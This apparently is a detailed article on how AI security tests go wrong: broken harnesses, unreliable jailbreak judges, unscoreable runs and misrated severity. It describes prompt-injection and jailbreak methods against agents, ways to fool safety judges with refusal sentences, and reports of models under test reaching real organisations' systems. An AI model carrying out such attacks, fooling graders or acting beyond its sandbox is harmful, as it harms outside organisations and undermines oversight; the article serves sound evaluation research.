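Many agents could also run commands on a computer. Some had a second model review the commands, but the reviewer tends to approve installing software packages and running tests, because coding agents routinely need to do both. An attacker who controls a package can put any code in it. Removing the command tool doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because an agent that can only write files may be able to change a settings file that another program later executes.

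Unrestricted network access let the red team send data out and connect directly to the agent's computer. Where the owner had limited outgoing connections, the red team had to do everything through the agent, which made its attacks slower and less reliable. So a test of the model alone can also exaggerate the danger, because an assistant that obeys a malicious email may have no way to send a file to the attacker.

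Finally, the team found passwords and access tokens stored as readable text in places such as settings files and command histories. Even when the network was closed, the team could often persuade an agent to reveal these secrets in the chat. A model cannot reveal real secrets if its test environment contains none.

NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many had each problem, so its account shows that these weaknesses recur but not how common they are. Another team of testers describes similar faults in an article on Mondaq, a website for legal and business articles. In one assistant, they found the safety rules in ordinary text files that the assistant's own account could edit, and they removed the rules. A test of only the replies might have shown that the model followed its rules, but not that a user could remove them.

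### Test environments that reached the internet

A test environment can also connect to systems the tester never meant to include. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that models under test had gained access to three organisations' real systems. These evaluations measured how well models could attack other systems, but they depended on the same kind of setup. Anthropic had believed the environment had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided it, had left the connection open. Neither company had properly checked it beforehand.

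Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a second false assumption. Irregular's engineers believed that nobody owned the name they had made up for the target company, but it matched a real web address.

Meta and Google later made similar disclosures. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently" given a model internet access. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed three incidents from May and said its testing partner had changed its processes. Irregular said that this model, too, should have had no internet access. Irregular attributes all the disclosed incidents to one issue in a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios.

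Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of them, so testers can't rely on spot checks to discover an open connection. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the environment being configured correctly. It now asks outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each challenge is solvable. It also attributes the incidents partly to the models themselves, so it doesn't present a better setup as a complete fix.

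The table lists the faults with a check for each.

| Fault | False result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The payload never reaches the model | Undelivered attacks count as failures | Put a harmless code beside each malicious instruction and look for it in the model's input |
| The attacking model refuses to write payloads | The target seems to have become more secure | Start with a set of familiar requests and count refusals separately |
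| A tool is broken | The harmful action never happens, whatever the model tries | Ask for a harmless version of the same action as the user |
| The session is logged out | Attempts on a login page count as failed attacks | Regularly request something that only a logged-in user can see |
| The version, permissions or safeguards differ from those in use | The system looks more or less secure than it is | Record the full configuration and compare it with the live system |
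| An output file is missing or a search ended early | An untested area looks clean | Compare the results received with the tests planned |
| The harness has only a one-line description of the target | Generic attacks fail and the target looks secure | Check whether the attacks use the target's own tools, data and routines |
| The agent does no useful work | The agent seems to resist every attack | Measure completed user tasks with and without attacks |
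| The test covers only the model's replies | Weaknesses in access, code execution, network and stored secrets stay hidden | Test the deployed system, using dummy secrets |
| The test environment has an unintended internet connection | Some runs measure attacks on the wrong target and may harm outsiders | Verify the isolation before every evaluation |

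## How attacks are judged successful, and how the judges err

Even if every email arrives and every tool works, a person or a program still has to decide which attacks succeeded. Noumi and colleagues' harness reported many successful jailbreaks, but when they read the responses, they found that most were refusals. The judge had searched for the harmful phrase, which the refusals quoted. The 330 successes in the email test could include many similar mistakes.

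### Four kinds of judge

A text-matching rule searches the response for certain words or patterns. For the email assistant, it might count a success whenever the reply contains "payroll file". Such a rule needs almost no computation and always gives the same result on the same text, but it would count both "Here is the payroll file" and "I won't send the payroll file" as successes. Other rules search for phrases typical of refusals and count everything else as a success, including gibberish.

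A state check looks at what the assistant did. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that AgentDojo uses small programs to inspect the simulated environment after each run, for example to see whether an email was sent or money was moved. A refusal that quotes the attacker can't trigger this kind of check, because no email was sent.

State checks tend to err in the other direction, by missing attacks that nearly worked, such as a transfer to the wrong account. In an example from *AgentArmor* (2025), an attacker wants all of a user's unread emails, and AgentDojo's check counts the attack as failed even if the attacker gets 99 out of 100. To catch such near misses, *Render Before Reading* adds a relaxed measure that also counts attempts at the harmful action with wrong or incomplete details. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026)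 found that four of the five benchmarks it reviewed rely mainly on strict yes-or-no checks of text, tool calls or the environment, and argues that these miss many partial successes.

State checks also work only if the attack changes something they can inspect. A jailbreak that asks for dangerous instructions produces only text, so the judge has to read that text. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) shows that a verdict based only on what the tested system wrote can be faked.

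Many testers now have a language model judge the response. Some use a classifier trained for the purpose, such as Meta's Llama Guard, and others give a general chat model a grading rubric. Either method can in principle recognise a refusal that quotes the attacker, but the result depends on details that reports often leave out. In an example from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a model graded responses from 1 to 5. The same grades gave a success rate of 4.6 percent when 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3 percent when only 5 did.

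People are the usual standard for checking the other three, but they are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree with each other.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* also compared eight automatic judges on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models attacked with GCG, the jailbreak that adds odd-looking text to a request. Human labellers found 48 real successes, or 4.6 percent. The table shows four of the judges, with the reported rates calculated from their errors.

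| Judge | Real successes found (of 48) | Failures counted as successes (of 992) | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation came closest to the human success rate even though it missed 35 of the 48 real successes, because it also counted more than 35 failed attacks as successes. A judge's overall rate can therefore be roughly right even when most of the responses it flags are not real successes. A model that had explicit criteria and gave a yes-or-no verdict agreed best with the human labels.

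All eight judges rejected 918 of the responses and accepted 10. They disagreed about the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 real successes. A judge can therefore classify the vast majority of responses correctly and still get the success rate badly wrong.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

Two numbers describe how a judge errs. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge catches a fraction TPR of the real successes, which contributes TPR × *a* to the reported rate. The other attempts, a share of 1 − *a*, are failures, and the judge wrongly adds a fraction FPR of them. So

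expected reported rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 emails really succeeded and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. Noumi and colleagues use these figures for a simple text-matching judge and describe them as illustrative, not measured. The judge counts 45 of the 50 real successes (0.9 × 50) and 285 of the 950 failures (0.3 × 950) as successes, 330 in total.

Only about 14 percent of the reported successes are real. This share, called the judge's precision, is so low because the test contains 19 failures for every success. If half of the emails had worked, the same judge would have reported 600 successes, three-quarters of them real. If none had worked, it would still have reported about 300, so fixing every weakness in the assistant could lower the reported success rate only from 33 to 30 percent.

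Solving the formula for *a* gives a correction:

*a* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the email test, the formula gives (0.33 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.05, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978) and recommends estimating the judge's error rates from a sample that people have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula. The formula fails if the judge is equally likely to mark successful and failed attacks as successes, because its verdicts then contain no information about which attacks worked.

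The correction can be very imprecise. Suppose the company runs the judge on 200 attacks it knows failed, and the judge marks 60 as successes. The estimated FPR is 30 percent, give or take about 6 points. If the true FPR is 25 percent, the corrected success rate is 12 percent. If it is 35 percent, the formula gives −4 percent, which is impossible. Even if the company knew both error rates exactly, chance variation in a random sample of 1,000 attempts would leave a 95 percent interval for the corrected success rate of about 0 to 10 percent.

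*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether AI systems recommend products that exist in a catalogue, applied the correction to four results on films, and three fell below zero because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the variance of the corrected result grows with 1/(TPR − FPR)², so halving the gap between the two rates makes the variance four times as large.

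Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This gives 4.5 percent in the email test, because the correction removes the false alarms but doesn't restore the five successes the judge missed. The precision also has to come from the same kind of test. On Gao's data, where people marked 45 percent of the responses as harmful, the HarmBench classifier had a precision of 84 percent. Gao's figures imply an FPR of about 16 percent, so if only 5 percent of the responses had been harmful, the precision would have been about 24 percent.

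With a test this small, the company might do better to have someone read all 330 reported successes. Only the five successes the judge missed would then be left uncounted. Reading a sample of the other 670 would help show whether the judge misses many more than expected.

### Adding a second judge

Testers can also send the 330 reported successes to a second judge, which Noumi and colleagues assume has a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.1. If the two judges err independently, the second keeps about 38 of the 45 real successes and 28 or 29 of the 285 false ones. About 67 remain, and 57 percent of them are real.

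The company now has far fewer records to read, but it misses 12 of the 50 real successes instead of 5. To miss as few as possible, it could send all 1,000 records to both judges and count a success whenever either judge found one. That would catch 49 of the 50 but add about 350 false alarms.

Two judges are independent here if, once we know whether an attack worked, knowing one judge's verdict doesn't help us predict the other's. Judges built on similar models are unlikely to be independent, because if one mistakes a detailed refusal for compliance, the other may well do the same. Suppose the second judge repeats the first one's mistake on half of the 285 false alarms and judges the rest independently. About 157 false alarms then remain alongside the 38 real successes, so only about one in five reported successes is real.

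Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. He had nine models from seven model families decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information is roughly

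effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

In the main test the correlation *r* was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their mistakes were independent, they would almost never all be wrong on even one. When the judges agreed unanimously, they were right only 91 percent of the time. The panel's majority vote was at best 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member.

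Choosing judges from different developers somewhat reduces the errors they share. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product descriptions for online shops, and found that the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But together the judges provided only about as much evidence as 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training didn't eliminate the shared errors. None of these studies dealt with attacks, so their exact figures may not carry over to security tests.

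Noumi and colleagues conclude that the second judge should differ from the first in a way that matters, such as by using a different kind of evidence. In the email test, after the first judge has read the assistant's reply, a state check can look for the payroll file in the outgoing mail. A refusal that quotes the attacker may fool the first judge, but the state check will find that no file was sent. *ACEA* (2026), a framework in which attacking and defending models compete, applies rules before using a model as a judge. If the tester has specified in advance what evidence would prove success, finding that evidence settles the outcome, and the model judges only what the evidence can't decide.

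Noumi and colleagues say the second stage of their own system, Inspectra, doesn't yet deliver the improvement they calculated. It is still a simple rule-based scorer rather than a judge from a different model family.

### One judge and two systems

A judge can make two equally secure systems look different even when it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on systems A and B both succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80 percent of the responses from each correctly. Yet the expected reported success rate is 46 percent for A and 60 percent for B.

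The judge makes different mistakes on the two systems. The reported rates and the 80 percent accuracy imply the following figures:

| System | TPR | FPR | Expected reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60 |

The judge misses more real successes on A than on B, but it counts fewer failed attacks as successes. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because both kinds of mistake lower it equally.

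The numbers are invented, but Chouldechova and colleagues give real cases of the same problem. An earlier team found that its judges often mistook the distinctive way Anthropic's Claude 2.1 responded safely for harmful compliance, but seldom made this mistake with other models. Judging errors can also distort comparisons between attacks. The meaningless strings in jailbreaks such as GCG may lead the target to produce odd or invented answers that judges mistake for success. When Huang and colleagues compared GCG with their own method, they found that their judge marked some responses as successes that contained only special symbols.

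Correcting the rates can make such a comparison worse. Suppose the tester measures the judge's error rates on A and uses them for both systems. A's corrected rate is 0.50, which is right, but B's is (0.60 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 0.73. The correction widens the gap between two equally secure systems from 14 percentage points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns against sharing one calibration across systems. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method, which few studies do.

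### What happened when Garak changed judges

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested how much the choice of judge matters in Garak, a widely used open-source scanner. Garak sends collections of attacks to a language model and reports the success rate for each category. Of its built-in judges, 82 percent use rules and the rest use models.

The researchers ran 25 of Garak's attack categories on three models, Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They used up to 100 prompts per category and repeated each scan three times, which produced about 23,000 responses. They scored every response twice, once with Garak's default judge for that category and once with the model Grok-4.1, which had general instructions for recognising a successful attack. Because both scored the same responses, any difference in the verdicts came from the judges.

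The two judges disagreed on more than 5 percent of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and the researchers call those 22 unstable. In six of them, the judges disagreed on more than half. Disagreement ranged from 1.3 percent in a category called "Continuation" to 97 percent in one called "Misleading", where the reported success rate depended almost entirely on which judge was used.

Because disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's default judges matched 72 percent of its labels, and Grok-4.1 matched 89 percent. The paper describes the difference as a gain in accuracy, which here means agreement with GPT-5.2.

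To check GPT-5.2, the first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with it on 93 percent. GPT-5.2 had counted ten failures as successes and missed four successes. The check was small, with about eight responses per category, and the only labeller was one of the researchers. It still supports the main finding. If GPT-5.2 was wrong on 7 percent of the responses, Grok-4.1's true accuracy was between 82 and 96 percent and the default judges' was between 65 and 79 percent, whichever responses GPT-5.2 got wrong.

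Replacing every rule with a model, however, was slightly less accurate than replacing most of them. Accuracy peaked at 89.9 percent when the team had replaced the judges in 17 of the 22 categories, then fell to 89.3 percent when it replaced the rest. In 4 categories, the default judges agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok-4.1 did. In "Leak Replay", for example, they scored 88 percent and Grok-4.1 scored 79. Replacing only the few worst judges raised accuracy to 82 percent and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan, compared with $5.25 for replacing them all.

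The team also tried a majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4. The vote agreed with GPT-5.2 on 88 percent of the responses, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone did, as one would expect from Kohli's results.

In the "Topic" category, no judge agreed with GPT-5.2 on more than 63 percent of the responses. GPT-5.2 may be the one at fault, since three of the four successes it missed in the human check came from that category. Erez and colleagues suggest that when every judge does badly, the definition of success may be unclear and the tester should revise or drop the attack.

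### How judge models cope with attacked responses

In 2024, Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a benchmark with its own automatic grader. According to Gao, their paper showed that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates were "empty", meaning the target didn't refuse but its answer had little real content. A judge that only looks for refusals would count every one of those answers as a success.

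Later work found that judges designed to read the content can also be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) used five attack methods on four open models and scored the responses with StrongREJECT's judge. People then labelled 6,642 responses that the judge had marked as harmful, and agreed that 1,437 of them, or 22 percent, were harmful. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) The labellers counted a response as harmful if it complied at least partly with the request, even if it was incorrect or unusable, so an unusually strict definition of harm doesn't explain the low figure.

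The researchers tried four other judges on a subset of these responses, chosen so that half were harmful. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than random guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45 percent of one model's responses to plain requests and 58 percent of another's.

Gao measured the same classifier's accuracy at 90 percent. The two results are compatible because the classifier was tested on very different responses. Gao used the collection that HarmBench's developers had built to validate the classifier. Schwinn and colleagues used only responses that one judge had already marked as successful attacks, which excluded the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Their study therefore gives good reason to distrust a reported success when nobody has read the response, but it doesn't show that judges are useless on ordinary test results.

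The study also gives evidence that a judge's false alarms inflate the success rate when an attack makes many attempts. The Best-of-N attack sends many slightly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and counts the request as a success if the judge accepts any response. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several reported successes for each request instead of stopping at the first.

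Gao also tested three small chat models as judges. They had the opposite fault and missed real harm. His precision and recall figures imply very different success rates for the same 596 responses:

| Judge | Real successes found | Reported successes that were real | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | (reference) | (reference) | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
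| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

A developer could therefore report a success rate of either 53 or 3 percent from the same responses. Larger chat models would probably judge more accurately, and some of the missed successes may come from the wording of the instructions, which Gao didn't tune.

He then took responses that the judges had correctly marked as harmful and added harmless text around the harmful part. This reversed between 57 and 100 percent of the chat models' verdicts, and adding just one refusal sentence reversed between 39 and 88 percent. The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict in only 3.4 percent of cases, but an attack that used the classifier's internal numbers reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Some of these samples were small. The highest rates come from the Qwen2.5-3B model, which had correctly marked only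 16 responses as harmful.

A judge can mistake a successful attack for a failed one even without deliberate deception, which most testers don't have to worry about. For example, a target might apologise and then comply anyway, and a judge that gives too much weight to the apology would record a failed attack.

### How far people agree

All of these studies treat human labels as the truth, but people also make mistakes. Gao had two people check 80 of the reversed verdicts, and they agreed on 75. All 80 responses turned out to be harmful, and in two of the five disagreements, the refusal sentence had misled one of the people too.

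How much labellers disagree depends heavily on the material. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), team members labelled 600 jailbreak attempts, and two people independently labelled a fifth of them, with a kappa of 0.80. The labellers were not experts in the subjects of the requests, so they judged whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to check, not whether it was correct. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.55 for a related task, judging whether prompts are harmful. The researchers had chosen borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong.

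*BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in several languages, asked ten people to judge each item. Individuals agreed with the benchmark's label for 73 percent of the responses and the majority agreed with it for 83 percent, so using several labellers removed some of the disagreement. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in the benchmark's labels, which a language model produced.

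People don't always judge the same response the same way, either. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 responses to jailbreaks and later relabelled 124 of them, giving the same label 93 percent of the time. An automatic grader also judged each response five times. When its verdicts were split, the person agreed with the overall verdict only 56 percent of the time, no more than chance would predict. When all five verdicts were the same, the person agreed 79 percent of the time. Repeated grading can therefore help find the responses a person should read, but a unanimous verdict from one grader isn't proof.

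The automatic grader missed 31 percent of the attacks that a person judged successful, so its labels made the safeguards look better than they were on this sample. The sample consisted mostly of responses that were difficult for the grader, and the human labels were one person's opinion.

Human labels are a weaker check on a judge when the labellers can see its verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which nudges the labeller towards agreeing. The *AI Security Leaderboard* team relabelled every case in which its automatic judges and the human labels differed, without seeing the earlier verdicts.

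In the payroll email example, people have to judge whether a file left the company, which is much easier than judging whether an essay is harmful. But someone still has to decide how to score a file that went to the wrong address, or a reply that revealed only two salaries. Two people could reasonably decide differently unless the company has written down its criteria beforehand.

### Attempts that nobody can score

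Some attempts can't be judged reliably because the run crashed, the response was cut off or the model's provider blocked it. Harnesses often record these attempts as failed attacks. Noumi and colleagues confirmed this in their trial of PyRIT and consider it the most consequential fault they found.

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes how researchers accidentally ran ASB, a benchmark for attacks on agents, four times on two models that couldn't accept the format of its messages. All 400 requests were rejected before they reached a model. ASB's only verdicts are success and failure, and it reported an attack success rate of 0 percent for each run. Anyone who saw only that figure could have concluded that both models were perfectly secure.

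The bias is harder to notice when only some attempts are unscoreable. Let *u*₁ be the share of real successes that are unscoreable, and *u*₀ the same share for real failures. If the harness records all of them as failed attacks, the judge's effective error rates become

observed TPR = TPR × (1 − *u*₁)

observed FPR = FPR × (1 − *u*₀).

The reported success rate falls in either case. If *u*₁ is larger than *u*₀, real successes disappear faster than false alarms, so a larger share of the remaining reported successes is false. Noumi and colleagues expect that *u*₁ is usually larger, because a provider is more likely to block a response when the attack is working. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Crashes unrelated to the attack should affect successes and failures about equally.

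Suppose the judge in the email test makes no mistakes, but 40 percent of the 50 real successes and 10 percent of the 950 failures are unscoreable. The judge can confirm only 30 successes. If the harness counts the other 20 as failed attacks, it reports a success rate of 3 percent instead of 5. Leaving out all 115 unscoreable attempts gives 30 out of 885, or 3.4 percent, which is still too low because successes were more likely than failures to be unscoreable.

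Noumi and colleagues recommend three verdicts: confirmed, rejected and unscoreable. An attempt is unscoreable if the run failed, if the budget for the second judge has run out, or if that judge abstains or changes its verdict when the tester rewords the rubric. The email test would then have 30 confirmed successes, 855 rejected attempts and 115 unscoreable ones. The true success rate would lie between 3 percent, if none of the 115 succeeded, and 14.5 percent, if all of them did. This wide range shows how much a repaired test could still change the result.

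A blocked response counts as a failed attack if the deployed assistant uses the same filter. It can't be scored if the filter is only part of the test setup, or if nobody knows whether the deployed assistant will use it.

Partial successes need separate treatment because an outcome can fall between success and failure even when the record is complete. *ACEA* originally recorded outcomes in two yes-or-no fields, which had no place for partial successes, and the results of one 30-round contest added up to only 27. It then replaced the two fields with a single three-level grade.

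A third verdict helps only if the harness detects that something went wrong. The method in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* marks a run as inconclusive when the run's transcript records the error. If an email disappears on its way to the mock inbox without an error message, the transcript doesn't record the loss, so the attack would still count as failed.

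## How evaluators misjudge the seriousness of a weakness

Suppose the company repairs its email test so that every email arrives, the tools work and the judge makes no mistakes. The success rate is now correct, but the company still can't tell from it which weakness to fix first, because the rate doesn't measure how many attackers can reach a weakness or how much harm a successful attack does.

### Estimating the expected loss

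A simple estimate of the risk multiplies three quantities:

expected loss per year = attackers per year who can reach the weakness × chance that each one succeeds within their attempts × harm per success.

Suppose the tester reports two weaknesses. A provocative email makes the assistant send a rude reply in 60 percent of attempts. An email with hidden instructions makes it send private files to an outside address in 0.5 percent of attempts. The tester measured these rates, but the company has to guess the number of attackers, their persistence and the harm.

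| | Rude reply | Private files |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 60% | 0.5% |
| Attackers per year | 200 | 10 |
| Attempts per attacker | 1 | 20 |
| Chance that an attacker succeeds | 60% | 9.5% |
| Harm per success | $50 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $6,000 | about $477,000 |

An attempt to provoke a rude reply is 120 times as likely to work as an attempt to cause the file leak, but the expected loss from the leak is about 80 times as large. A company that fixed its weaknesses in order of how often attacks succeed would fix the rude replies before the more serious file leak.

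The guesses could be far off. Suppose the company is 90 percent sure of each of these ranges for the file leak: 1 to 30 attackers, a 2 to 18 percent chance that each succeeds, and $50,000 to $2 million of harm. Multiplying the lowest values gives an expected loss of $1,000, and multiplying the highest gives about $11 million. But the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the expected loss is about $7,000 to $1.6 million. Even the bottom of that range is above $6,000, so the leak should still come first unless the company has badly underestimated the cost of rude replies.

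A perfect security test would remove the uncertainty about the attacker's chance of success, but the range would narrow only to about $8,500 to $1.3 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of attackers and the harm, neither of which the test measures.

The estimate has other limits. Attackers prefer profitable weaknesses, so their number could grow from ten to a thousand once somebody publishes an email that works. The formula also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million as equal to a certain loss of $100,000, although only the first could bankrupt the company. Some harms, such as a threat to an employee's safety, are hard to express in dollars.

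### Harmless requests that count as dangerous

A test overstates the danger if its list of harmful requests includes harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues found many harmless requests among the 160 in Chu and colleagues' list, and not only in the political category.

Chouldechova and colleagues became suspicious because models often complied with the plain requests, without any jailbreak. The rate was 52 percent for Vicuna 7B, an open model, and reached 80 to 94 percent in categories such as adult content. Either the models were very unsafe or the requests weren't harmful. One adult-content request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult website subscriptions work. Answering these wouldn't violate the companies' policies on any reasonable reading. They don't say how many of the 160 requests have this problem.

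They published a full review only for the ten political requests and judged just one a clear violation of the policy. That request asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. In the example answers that Chu and colleagues supplied, Llama 3 refused it but gave some kind of answer to the other nine, often a generic template or a request for more details. A judge that counted every answer as a success would have reported a 90 percent success rate on these examples, even though the model refused the only clear violation.

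These judgements rest on the researchers' own reading of the policy, and their view that two of the requests were harmless is debatable. One asked for a set of policy proposals for a candidate, and the other for a large number of social media posts promoting a campaign. The researchers judged them harmless because a model would need more details before it could comply, but they concede that a model might break the policy by supplying those details itself. Llama 3 did supply the missing details for one of the borderline requests, choosing a national health insurance scheme as the subject of a speech. A stricter reader might find more violations, but could hardly call all ten requests clear breaches.

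Chu and colleagues also compared categories of requests and found that jailbreaks worked best on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues object that nobody had matched the difficulty of the requests across categories, so those in one category might be much harder than those in another. They would accept the comparison if each category contained the requests that real users make. Even then, it would show only how often the system misbehaves in each category, and failures in a category where they are rare could still do the most harm.

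### How a serious weakness gets a low rating

An average success rate can hide one scenario that attackers often break, as it did in Anthropic's computer-use tests of Opus 5. An average severity score can also hide a severe finding. If nine findings score 2.0 and one scores 9.5, the average is 2.75, which counts as "Low" on the usual ten-point scale. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, tells users of its AI scoring scheme not to average scores, because the step from 5 to 6 needn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. A report should give the worst result alongside any average.

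Small weaknesses can also combine into a serious one. Suppose the tester finds that the assistant adds everyone who emails it to its contacts, saves notes from emails in its long-term memory, and sends files to contacts without asking anyone. Each finding looks minor. But a stranger could email once to become a contact, plant a note saying that he receives the payroll file every month, and wait for the assistant to send it. If the three steps work 90, 50 and 40 percent of the time, independently of each other, the whole attack works 18 percent of the time. The attack succeeds less often than any single step, but when it does, the company loses its payroll file, and none of the three ratings includes that harm.

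Raters also struggle with such contributing weaknesses in ordinary software. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked security professionals to rate a web server that reveals its version number. This does no damage by itself, but it helps an attacker look up known flaws. The official rules give a weakness that causes no damage a severity of "None", but only 9 percent of the raters chose that. The most common rating was "Medium". One participant picked values arbitrarily until the formula gave a low score. A rating of "None" leaves out the help that the weakness gives an attacker, while "Medium" exaggerates what it does alone. Testers can avoid this choice by reporting the whole chain as a separate finding.

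A rating can also become too low after the test. Suppose hidden instructions can change the wording of a reply that an AI assistant drafts and an employee checks before sending. The harm is small. Later, the company lets the assistant send replies unchecked, but nobody repeats the test because the model hasn't changed. The attack may well succeed as often as before, but the attacker can now write to customers in the company's name. OWASP recommends a new assessment whenever developers add tools, models, memory, other agents or outside connections, and advises assessors to consider how the parts interact.

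Finally, evaluators can underestimate a risk when no attack succeeds in testing, because they multiply the harm by a success rate of zero. If the file-leak attack had failed in all 1,000 attempts, the estimated loss would have been zero. By the 3/*n* rule, however, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent per attempt. With ten attackers, 20 attempts each and $500,000 of harm, that rate would mean an expected loss of about $290,000 a year.

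### What CVSS rates

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an industry standard for rating weaknesses in software. In version 3.1, a rater answers eight questions. Four are about how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether another person must act. Three are about the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, "scope", is whether the attack affects anything beyond the security authority of the vulnerable component. A formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is "High" and anything above that is "Critical".

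FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, states that the system measures severity and not risk. The base score covers only properties that stay the same wherever people use the software, so it leaves out the number of likely attackers and the value of a particular company's files. Optional scores can adapt it to a company's circumstances, but Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 users and found that only 55 percent used them at work, while 56 percent used CVSS in their risk assessments.

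The payroll email shows how CVSS works and where it fits AI systems badly. Assume that anyone can send the email over the internet without an account, that the attack isn't complex, and that it exposes confidential files without changing or deleting anything. Two questions are still hard to answer. An employee has to ask the assistant to summarise the mail, which may or may not count as user interaction. The assistant and the payroll folder may or may not fall under the same security authority. The formula gives these scores:

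| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| No user interaction | 7.5 (High) | 8.6 (High) |
| User interaction | 6.5 (Medium) | 7.4 (High) |

None of the eight CVSS questions covers how often the attack works. Many ordinary software flaws work every time the conditions are right, but a language model may follow the instructions in an email once and ignore the same email the next 199 times. The closest question, about complexity, has only two answers and concerns conditions outside the attacker's control. Answering "high" would lower the score from 7.5 to 5.9, whether the email worked half the time or once in 200 attempts. CVSS also doesn't account for how many attempts an attacker can make.

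### How far raters agree on severity

Wunder and colleagues tested whether people who use CVSS rate the same weakness the same way. Their 196 participants had used it for 6.5 years on average. Each rated four of eight weaknesses, which the researchers chose because they were common and because experts had described parts of the rating as contentious.

On scope, about 60 percent of participants answered "unchanged" and 40 percent "changed" for all five weaknesses where researchers examined the question. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to ten coin tosses. Participants also disagreed about user interaction. In one case, malicious code on a website ran whenever someone opened the page, and 58 percent said that this required user interaction. The official examples support this answer, because the victim has to visit the page. By the same reasoning, an employee's request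 to summarise the mail would probably count as user interaction too, but many raters would evidently disagree.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same weaknesses again, and 68 percent of them changed at least one severity level. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 percent) changed. 27 were higher and 24 were lower, so the raters hadn't simply become stricter.

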